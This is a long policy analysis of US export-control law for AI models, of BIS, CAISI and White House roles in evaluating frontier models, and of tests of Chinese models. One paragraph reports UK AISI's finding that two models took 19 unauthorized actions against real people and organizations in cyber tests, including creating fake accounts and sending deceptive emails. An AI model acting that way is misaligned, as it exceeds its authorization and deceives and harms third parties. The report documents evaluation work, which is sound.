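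The second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports," is dated January 11, 2011 (BIS, *Advisory Opinions*). It dealt with foreign IT administrators who maintain a cloud provider's machines and might see customers' files. The provider did not need a deemed-export license for them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). BIS reasoned that the provider was not exporting its customers' data (National Law Review, *Cloud-Based Export Compliance*, 2014).

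The third opinion is the closest to the case of an AI model. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answers a company that asked about applications customers use entirely on an American server, without downloading them. BIS answered that "there is no export of software". It applied this to foreign government agencies too, so they could use certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a license, even if they would have needed one to download them.

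Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it as if it were installed at home, apart from a slight lag. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but BIS chose the literal reading, companies relied on it widely, and all three opinions were still on the BIS website in summer 2026.

Even so, an AI company can't rely on these opinions completely. In the 2009 opinion, BIS assumed that the provider did not see the application the customer was running, whereas an AI company built the application and can read the traffic. BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. In 2014 it also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. The 2011 opinion is about customers' data, so it doesn't cover foreign staff who handle an AI company's own weights.

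BIS also noted in 2009 that a service outside the EAR can still need a license under § 744.6. An American provider needs one if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the service will directly help someone develop or use missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. An AI company that knowingly helped a foreign nerve gas program without a license would break this rule even if it had exported nothing. But the rule would not justify cutting off every foreign customer.

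### Four examples

| Situation | What the foreign person or server receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company copies its weights, unencrypted, to a server in Frankfurt. | The complete file | Yes, whether the weights are software or technology |
| A Brazilian engineer on a work visa opens the weights in San Francisco. | The weights themselves | Probably a deemed export to Brazil, unless weights count as object code |
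| A chatbot user in France asks for help with a cover letter. | A few paragraphs of text | Probably not |
| The same user gets working exploit code. | Text that may itself be software or technology | Possibly an export of the code, but not of the model |

An export doesn't always need a license. Since November 2026, no entry on the control list has covered model weights, so the company in the first example could generally send them to Frankfurt without a license, unless BIS had told it in writing that it needed one or a restricted party was involved.

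The Brazilian engineer's legal position depends on whether the job requires handling the weights directly. Few jobs at an AI company do. A salesperson who uses the model through an internal chat window receives only text, like the user in France. The June order covered employees with and without access to the weights. Rozenshtein points out that even a control on the weights alone could exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix a safety problem.

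In the French example, the reply leaves the United States, but advice on a cover letter is neither software nor technology in the legal sense, so the company has transmitted no item. The user's password doesn't change this, because it gives access to an account, not to the file of weights.

Exploit code is harder to classify. If the vulnerability and the method of attack are already public, the exclusion for published information may apply. If they are new, the company may have sent controlled technology to France, and whether it needed a license depends on the specific code and the destination country.

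### Can Commerce rely on its power over emerging technology?

The part of ECRA that Lutnick cited, section 4817 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An is-informed letter fits that description well, so Commerce had a strong legal basis for using one.

However, the section applies only to technology that the government has "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Identification ordinarily requires interagency consultation and public comment, and there is no public sign that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 went through that process. On June 18, two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled it to skip those steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

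Kessler, the head of BIS, may be right that most is-informed letters need no interagency review, but under section 4817 the departments take part earlier, when the government identifies the technology.

The more natural reading is that an interim control fills the gap between identifying a technology and publishing full regulations for it. Commerce could argue, with some force, that an interim control is for emergencies and would be of little use if officials had to collect public comments first. The section also requires Commerce to consider the lists of restricted countries and the likely end users when it sets the level of control. An order that imposed the same requirement on Canada and China does not seem to reflect that consideration.

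Even a valid interim control under section 4817 covers only the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of a technology. If a French user's chat with a model is none of these, the control does not apply to it.

### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Lutnick's other provision, the military-intelligence rule in § 744.22 of the EAR, avoids the identification problem because it covers any item subject to the EAR, listed or not.

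Commerce could defend a worldwide order by arguing that Anthropic did not know who was behind each account. A Chinese intelligence officer could sign up from Paris under a French name or buy access from someone in Brazil. Mondaq accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing a risk, but it found no precedent for a requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country or use.

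This argument would apply to almost anything. Chip buyers also lie about who they are, and BIS normally deals with this by restricting certain destinations and users and holding sellers responsible if they ignore warning signs. The same intelligence officer could also use an American's account, which the order left legal. Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help with. Like section 4817, this provision applies only to exports, reexports and transfers.

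### Are the answers themselves controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggested another theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The EAR already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use that equipment or software, the answer may be "technology" under the EAR. The Harvard Law Review acknowledges that this theory solves the problem of release, since the user receives the answer.

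This seems to be the strongest argument available to the government. If a consultant in Boston would need a license to email controlled technical information to someone in Shanghai, it is hard to see why a company should be exempt because a model wrote the message.

But the theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. His letter covered all of the models' answers, including harmless ones such as cover letters and recipes, and did not name any controlled items that those answers would help someone make. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and Rozenshtein notes that the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so a ban on access to future answers restricts potential access, which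 BIS has said is not a release.

### Is distillation a way of transferring the model?

A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this to its models. Hoefer mentions a report that the June order came partly from fears that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it this way. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

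Commerce could argue that access to a model is equivalent to release if users can collect enough answers to copy its abilities, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing a chat to object code, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a controlled release.

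The comparison fits foreigners in the United States better than those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. But a user abroad who queries a model doesn't receive its object code either, as BIS recognized in 2014.

The amount of use also matters. Suppose a laboratory needs a million answers of about 1,000 tokens each to distill a model. That is a billion tokens, or roughly 4 gigabytes of text, compared with 2,000 gigabytes for the weights in the earlier example. Training on those answers produces a different model, which may be weaker than the original. A person asking 50 questions a day would take about 55 years to collect as many answers. Distillation is therefore a reason to watch for very heavy or coordinated use, and perhaps to license it, but a poor reason to require a license for a single question from a tourist.

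### Informational materials and free speech

The government might have done better with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is the basis of many sanctions and covers some services as well as goods. The Treasury Department has used it to restrict certain cloud-based services to Russia. But IEEPA has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and its Berman Amendment bars the government from using the act to control "informational materials".

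The Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the EAR lack. That seems right for the EAR in general but not for the power Lutnick cited. Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use that power on any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. If a model's answers are informational materials, Commerce can't restrict them as an emerging technology.

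Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argued that a model's answers fall under the exception. An explanation of how a well-known software flaw works is much like an article in a computer magazine. But the exception is usually understood to cover material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only after someone asks. Working exploit code is also more like a tool than an article.

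The exclusion for published software is less promising. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on it because it covers software that has been widely disseminated. But although the public could use Fable 5, nobody could download a copy. The public could not even use Mythos 5.

A company that needs a license before its model may answer foreigners' questions could also make a constitutional argument that the government is restricting its speech in advance, because its engineers decided what the model should discuss and refuse. The government would answer that nobody chose the words of any particular reply, and that its concern was what the model could do, regardless of the opinions the model expressed. A rule limited to working exploit code would be easier to defend than the June order, which also stopped essays and legal research. The nearest precedents are the encryption cases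 of the 1990s, but they were about code that people had written.

### No court has ruled

Legion signaled that it would seek an injunction against the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It dropped the suit once access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, says the case raised broader questions about government authority.

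Anthropic won a case against the government on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found a violation of the company's constitutional rights. Her ruling did not address the export order. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether using a model over the internet is an export.

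Commerce has not given up its position either. In his June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News, Lutnick still referred to exports of the two models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". He did not concede that Anthropic had never needed a license.

### Does renting chips count?

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia never takes possession of them, just as a chatbot user never receives the model's weights. The 2009 opinion was about this kind of service. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that BIS still did not consider cloud computing an export in January 2026.

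The remote access rule of November 2026 gets around this by regulating the hardware and treating a later switch to Chinese customers as an in-country transfer of the chips. The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as calling this "a logical extension of existing controls".

The claim has some support. In 2009, BIS said that people from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria were not allowed to remotely use computers exported under one license exception, even when the computers provided a service outside the EAR. This restriction did not apply to cloud systems in which nobody could tell which machine a person was using. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also makes approval depend partly on the buyer's procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users.

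Those restrictions were attached to a particular license or exception, so anyone who relied on it had reason to know about them. The new rule also covers operators that installed their chips before it existed. WilmerHale interprets the rule as a claim of authority over a service that foreign companies provide abroad, and as a significant exception to the 2009 advice.

BIS can answer that an in-country transfer includes a change of end use or end user. That argument holds only if a company in Shenzhen that rents computing power in Johor legally counts as using the chips. In 2009 BIS accepted that such a customer was buying a service.

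The same approach would be of limited use for AI models. If an American company runs its model in a Frankfurt data center, the weights have left the United States, and BIS could perhaps license that export on condition that certain foreigners not use the model. If the weights stay in Texas, BIS has no export to put conditions on. Whether a French user is covered could therefore depend on which data center handled the question, which the user cannot know.

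### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill to settle much of this question, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA as a separate activity that Commerce can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Senate has not passed it.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act said existing law was inadequate. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. BIS had called for the bill to pass, according to WilmerHale.

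Critics of the June order take this as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used. The evidence is useful but not decisive. A bill from 2026 shows what its supporters believed then, which is a weak guide to what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt. BIS's support for the bill is more awkward for the government, because Commerce backed a new law on remote access and then acted as if it didn't need one.

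The two chambers are also considering quite different bills. The House text covers any foreign person's use of any item under US export jurisdiction, if the secretary of commerce decides that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told colleagues before the vote that the bill applied to "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That phrase is not in the House bill. It comes from the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the month before.

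The Senate bill covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only access from abroad through "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power rather than finished applications. The secretary would have to find that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, and the secretary's authority would expire after ten years.

The House bill would probably have allowed the June order, including the restriction on foreigners inside the United States, if a court accepted that a model is an item. The Senate bill would not have allowed it, because a chatbot is a finished application and most of the people the order affected had no connection to the four countries.

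## Who decides: the evaluators, the export regulator or the White House?

Formally, CAISI tests AI models and BIS licenses exports. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, has also been responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to warrant an early look by the government. But a smaller, less formal group of White House officials and the treasury secretary made most of the big decisions of 2026.

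### Reports to BIS, tests at NIST

Under President Biden, the export regulator, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was supposed to learn what developers had found in their own safety tests. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their work, and Commerce gave the job to BIS. BIS sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), that September.

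A company would have had to tell BIS every quarter about any training run of more than 10^26 operations that it was carrying out or planned to start within six months. Owners of computing clusters with fast links between the machines would also have had to report if the cluster's theoretical maximum speed reached 10^20 operations per second. Roughly 50,000 H100s, at their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would reach that threshold.

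BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS wanted to know whether a model could help a terrorist group make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence events, or copy itself.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act rather than export law. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president collect information from industry. BIS argued that military suppliers would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and who was making them. It estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year doing so.

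NIST's testers could not compel companies to do anything, so they depended on agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left out other leading developers and did not provide for publishing anything about the tests. BIS would have been able to compel companies to hand over their own results, but it had no testers to check them. A duty to report every danger found also gives a company a reason not to look very hard.

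President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending BIS's instruction to use the Defense Production Act on AI developers. The revocation left the act in place, so a president could give BIS the same instruction again. BIS appears never to have finished the reporting rule or formally withdrawn it.

### What CAISI's mandate covers

CAISI's current duties date from June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses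 foreign models, looks for backdoors in them, and follows international competition in AI.

Lutnick also gave CAISI the task of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This fits badly with its other tasks, because the office that measures how dangerous American models are is also supposed to defend American technology from foreign regulators who share that concern.

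CAISI's mandate mentions BIS once, at the end, where it says CAISI will "regularly collaborate and coordinate" with other parts of NIST and with other Commerce bureaus, "including BIS". This obligation is weak because it gives CAISI no right to see or comment on license applications, and BIS can issue an is-informed letter without asking what CAISI's tests found.

A month later the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a larger role in evaluation. According to Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan*, the plan put CAISI in charge of working with developers to assess the national security risks of frontier models. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed this part but warned that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did. The executive order that followed eleven months later gave the lead to others.

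### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce restricted the two Anthropic models. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a system for reviewing the most capable models.

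| Task | Who does it | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | They must consult Commerce, through the director of NIST. |
| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting White House, CISA and Pentagon officials | None named |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | They must consult Commerce, through the director of NIST. |
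| Choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early | The government and the developer together | None named |
| Run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, after consulting the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director | None named |

The order does not mention CAISI. It allows the three agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they may involve CAISI but don't have to.

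The benchmark is also narrower than CAISI's work because it covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model long before the public does, although the period is usually described as 30 days before release. If a company planned to give its model to a group of banks on September 1 and to everyone else in October, the government's access could start on August 2.

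The trusted partners are meant to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers get it. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. Vivek Chilukuri, in comments published by CNAS (2026), doubted that this would help them much, because many of them have barely adopted the security practices of ten years ago. He added that early access gives them a longer list of weaknesses but no staff to repair them.

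The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Commerce still required an export license ten days later. The limit applies only to section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A developer could therefore read the order as a promise of voluntary review and still receive a binding letter from BIS.

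Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. Its section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who wanted model evaluation to give more weight to security concerns. People familiar with the matter told the paper that some officials were annoyed because they thought the new group would duplicate CAISI's existing work.

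### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps write the standard and then decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the classified process has the standing or expertise to catch a mistake, so if the benchmark overstated what a model could do in a real attack, the agency that designed it would have to notice the error itself.

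The order's wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA director decides. It gives the director "such a determination" right after a passage about setting the threshold. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold, deciding that a given model has crossed it, or both. The federation takes it to mean both, which seems the most sensible reading because someone has to make each decision and the order names no one else.

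The federation would keep the benchmark secret but bring in outside assessors. It suggests federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's security center, which have cleared staff and secure buildings and take no money from the developers whose models they would judge. Government officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because a company that the government turns down currently has no way of knowing why.

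The assessors would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the NSA, because their centers work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The assessors might catch technical errors, which are the federation's main concern, but they would be poorly placed to resist a director who had already decided that a model was dangerous.

The NSA may also have mixed motives, because it protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities is useful for both. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts this arrangement with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and leaves records that courts and journalists can examine.

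### How the framework has worked since August 2026

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so observers had expected to see it. A White House official told Axios that the framework's being unclassified was no reason to broadcast it to everyone. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, joined a White House meeting about the framework on August 4.

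Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it, whose accounts Nolan (2026) collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present a national security risk, but one source said it defines neither term clearly. Companies were told to submit versions as close to launch as possible. A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, so no single agency can be held responsible for the result.

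Testers who get a late version can attack the safeguards that the public will face, which is what mattered in the dispute over Fable 5. But if they find a serious problem in the last month before release, the company has little time to fix it and is under great pressure to argue that it isn't serious.

Submitting a model may also disrupt a developer's own work. Nolan cites an Axios report that models under review are to stay in high-security environments, with limits on employee access. Developers often use an unreleased model themselves for months, for example to write code, so a company might lose the use of its best model while the government examined it. But models in internal use can also cause harm, and most earlier oversight proposals did not cover them.

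Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan points out that this seems to exclude the Chinese models U.S. officials worry about most. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because a Chinese developer was never likely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA, and CAISI can download an open-weight model once it is released. American open-weight developers complain that customers may prefer a competitor's closed model if it seems to have government approval.

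A chip designer can calculate a product's total processing performance and compare it with a published threshold, but an AI developer has no similar way to tell whether its model will be reviewed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the government could publish a screen that tells developers whether to expect a review, and keep the tests behind it classified. The drawback is that companies will design products to fall just below a published limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Without a public screen, though, developers have to ask whether they are covered, and officials can give different companies different answers without anyone finding out.

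Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues for keeping the review secret. In its view, nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is no secret safety test to reveal. The review's practical use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which a government would naturally keep private.

This probably describes accurately what the NSA can get from 30 days with a model. But it supports secrecy for an intelligence exercise that has no consequences for the developer. If officials also use the results to decide who may have the model, the companies affected have a much stronger claim to know the criteria.

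Few facts have emerged since. CBS News reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the review of the Astra model "productive", but he did not say what it found. The Protect Democracy lawsuit, covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026), had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed very little. There is no public example of the NSA designating a model or declining to, so the public cannot tell whether the threshold is high or low.

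### CAISI's directors and money

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, confirmed his resignation on July 20, after about three months as director. In early November the office still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in.

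CAISI had a new director when the June crisis began and had no director of its own when the framework came into use. An experienced director with good contacts might have got the testers heard in June, though Bessent and the president's other advisers would still have outranked anyone in that post.

CAISI is also small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

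Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts it at about eight times. Six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so the two sources roughly agree on the British budget and differ mainly over whether to count the loan in CAISI's funding. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

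Money matters because testers can earn much more at the companies they test. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, and suggested bringing in talented people for limited "tours of duty". That would help with hiring, but many testers would then expect to work for a developer a year or two later, a drawback for an office that has to give developers unwelcome findings.

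### The move toward the White House

The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on October 12, 2026. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

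According to a senior Commerce official in the same report, Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month the White House removed Burns. If the account is right, CAISI was already partly under White House management when it tested Fable 5, and the October plan made an existing arrangement more formal.

Events since then are less clear. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions. The center is still legally part of NIST, and no public document seems to have changed its mandate.

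Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Both could be right, because an adviser working near the president's staff gets more attention than one in a Maryland laboratory but also learns much sooner which findings would be inconvenient.

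Power is divided even within the White House. Trump appointed the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as AI czar in October to coordinate the government's work. Three CAISI officials who answer to Kratsios and Cairncross would therefore advise two of the people Clayton is supposed to coordinate.

### Who wrote the remote access rule?

The remote access rule was the largest rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued that year. In its November 15 press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House staff who coordinate security policy.

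Agencies often consult others about a rule, but they seldom announce that someone else wrote it. BIS may have wanted to share the credit, or to show who should receive complaints. The release gives no reason, and it contains no quotation from Lutnick or the head of BIS.

The Treasury's role is surprising because it does not review export licenses. Its sanctions work gives it experience with hidden ownership and foreign subsidiaries, which may be a good practical reason to involve it, since the rule relies heavily on tracing who ultimately owns a data center's customers. However, the legal authority belongs to Commerce, and BIS will have to defend the rule, answer the public comments and process the licenses.

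The Treasury also comes first among the agencies in Executive Order 14409, and Amazon's chief executive called Bessent in June. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House economic official pushed for terms closer to what David Sacks wanted. Lutnick signed the letters that imposed and lifted the restrictions, but he seems to have had less influence over them than his signature suggests.

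CAISI is weak, but BIS, which has legal powers that CAISI lacks, did not fully control its own decisions either. Even if the two offices had worked together perfectly in 2026, people outside Commerce might still have made the important choices.

### Should testers and regulators be separate?

The main argument for keeping the evaluators separate from the export regulator is that developers let CAISI test versions of their models that lack safeguards, though no law requires them to. They have less reason to do so if a bad result can lead to a license requirement.

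Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving testers full rather than limited access raises their chance of finding a serious flaw by 20 percentage points. If the company can quietly repair the flaw, the finding saves it $10 million, so full access is worth $2 million on average. Now suppose that one finding in ten leads to a two-week ban that costs the company $200 million. Full access then raises the chance of a ban by only 2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.1), but the expected cost is $4 million, so the company is better off offering limited access.

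Events in June suggest that a company can't avoid trouble by keeping its distance from the testers, though the example assumes it can. Amazon raised the alarm, so Anthropic would have gained nothing by refusing to cooperate with CAISI. The head of BIS has also hinted that companies that ignore the voluntary program could face restrictions. A developer is therefore more likely to take part but cooperate less than to refuse openly. For example, it might provide the model late or assign no engineers to help. This is worse in one respect, because the testers may not notice it.

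The companies' behavior partly supports the argument. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and analysts told the newspaper that developers might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would delay a model. OpenAI probably acted partly because it prefers a tester that cannot stop it, but the concern about access is still real.

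Separating testing from licensing also protects the test results from bias. An office that has imposed a restriction has to defend it and will be tempted to prefer tests that make it look justified. An administration that wants American models to sell well abroad will be tempted to prefer tests that make restrictions look unnecessary. Testers with no stake in the license can report that a jailbreak is minor or serious without contradicting their own department's earlier decision.

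The argument for joining the two functions is that expertise does little good if decision-makers don't use it. In June the testers seem to have had little influence, and the head of BIS later referred Congress to CAISI for the analysis behind the order. Each office could refer questions to the other, and nobody had to put the technical case in writing.

Offices that both test and regulate work reasonably well in other fields. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as the AP story notes, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets safety standards. It doesn't need much candor from carmakers, because it can buy a car from a dealer. An AI regulator would depend more on developers' candor, because it can't buy an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The comparison is closer once a model is on sale, because a regulator could then test the public version without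 anyone's permission.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an agency created by law to review the security of frontier models, alongside new legal powers for emergencies. To the objection that industry would capture such an agency or politicians would misuse it, Rasser replies that the present system already has these problems, since two models went offline worldwide because of one company's unverified claim about another company's product. He is right that informality gave no protection in June, but an agency would not necessarily do better. A president who can remove CAISI's director after four days would try to choose the new agency's leaders too, so Rasser's proposal depends on how well the law insulates them.

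The plan to move CAISI's leaders to the White House would put testers' neutrality in doubt by bringing them close to political decisions, yet it would give them no right to be heard. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, argues that oversight belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A modest alternative would be to leave the testers at NIST and require BIS to obtain their written opinion before it restricts a model, or shortly afterwards in an emergency. This would keep the testers separate without isolating them. BIS could overrule them, but it would have to do so on the record.

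### How Britain divides the work

In Britain, the testers and the licensing officials report to different ministers. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the Department for Business and Trade issues export licenses, with advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no power to block a model.

Yet Transformer finds that the UK AI Security Institute has more influence within its own government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director since September 2025 used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Such ties to political leaders and the intelligence services worry CAISI's critics.

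Despite its close ties, UK AISI disclosed in summer 2026 that two American models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests, such as creating fake accounts and sending deceptive emails. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The disclosure also embarrassed the institute, because it had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. At the time, CAISI was under instructions to stop publishing its assessments.

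The British institute's organizational structure does not explain all of its success. Part of the difference may be that less is at stake in London. Britain has no export license to withhold from Anthropic or OpenAI, and its ministers have less reason to worry that a report will hurt a national champion. The institute also has a much larger budget and has not lost a series of directors to political disputes.

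Separating testing from the power to restrict models has not guaranteed access either. Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, even though the institute could not have restricted the model. British findings can also have consequences that British officials do not control. For example, Lutnick could have cited the jailbreak that UK AISI reported in June.

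## What do tests of Chinese models say about the chip controls?

CAISI also tests Chinese models, and people on every side of the chip debate cite estimates of how far those models trail American ones. David Sacks, for example, argued that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The chip controls exist partly to keep China behind, but money, talent, copying and smuggling also affect the lag, so its size alone doesn't show how well the controls work.

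### What CAISI has found

CAISI runs open-weight Chinese models on its own servers, so it doesn't need the developers' permission. The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

CAISI released the first evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. In software engineering and cybersecurity, it solved over 20% more tasks. Two months later, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had become the most capable Chinese model.

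In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the list in advance, so it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. The gap varied greatly between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of high school competition problems, but DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

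Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was less far behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity the lag was about four months. But GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench, significantly below Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had said its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

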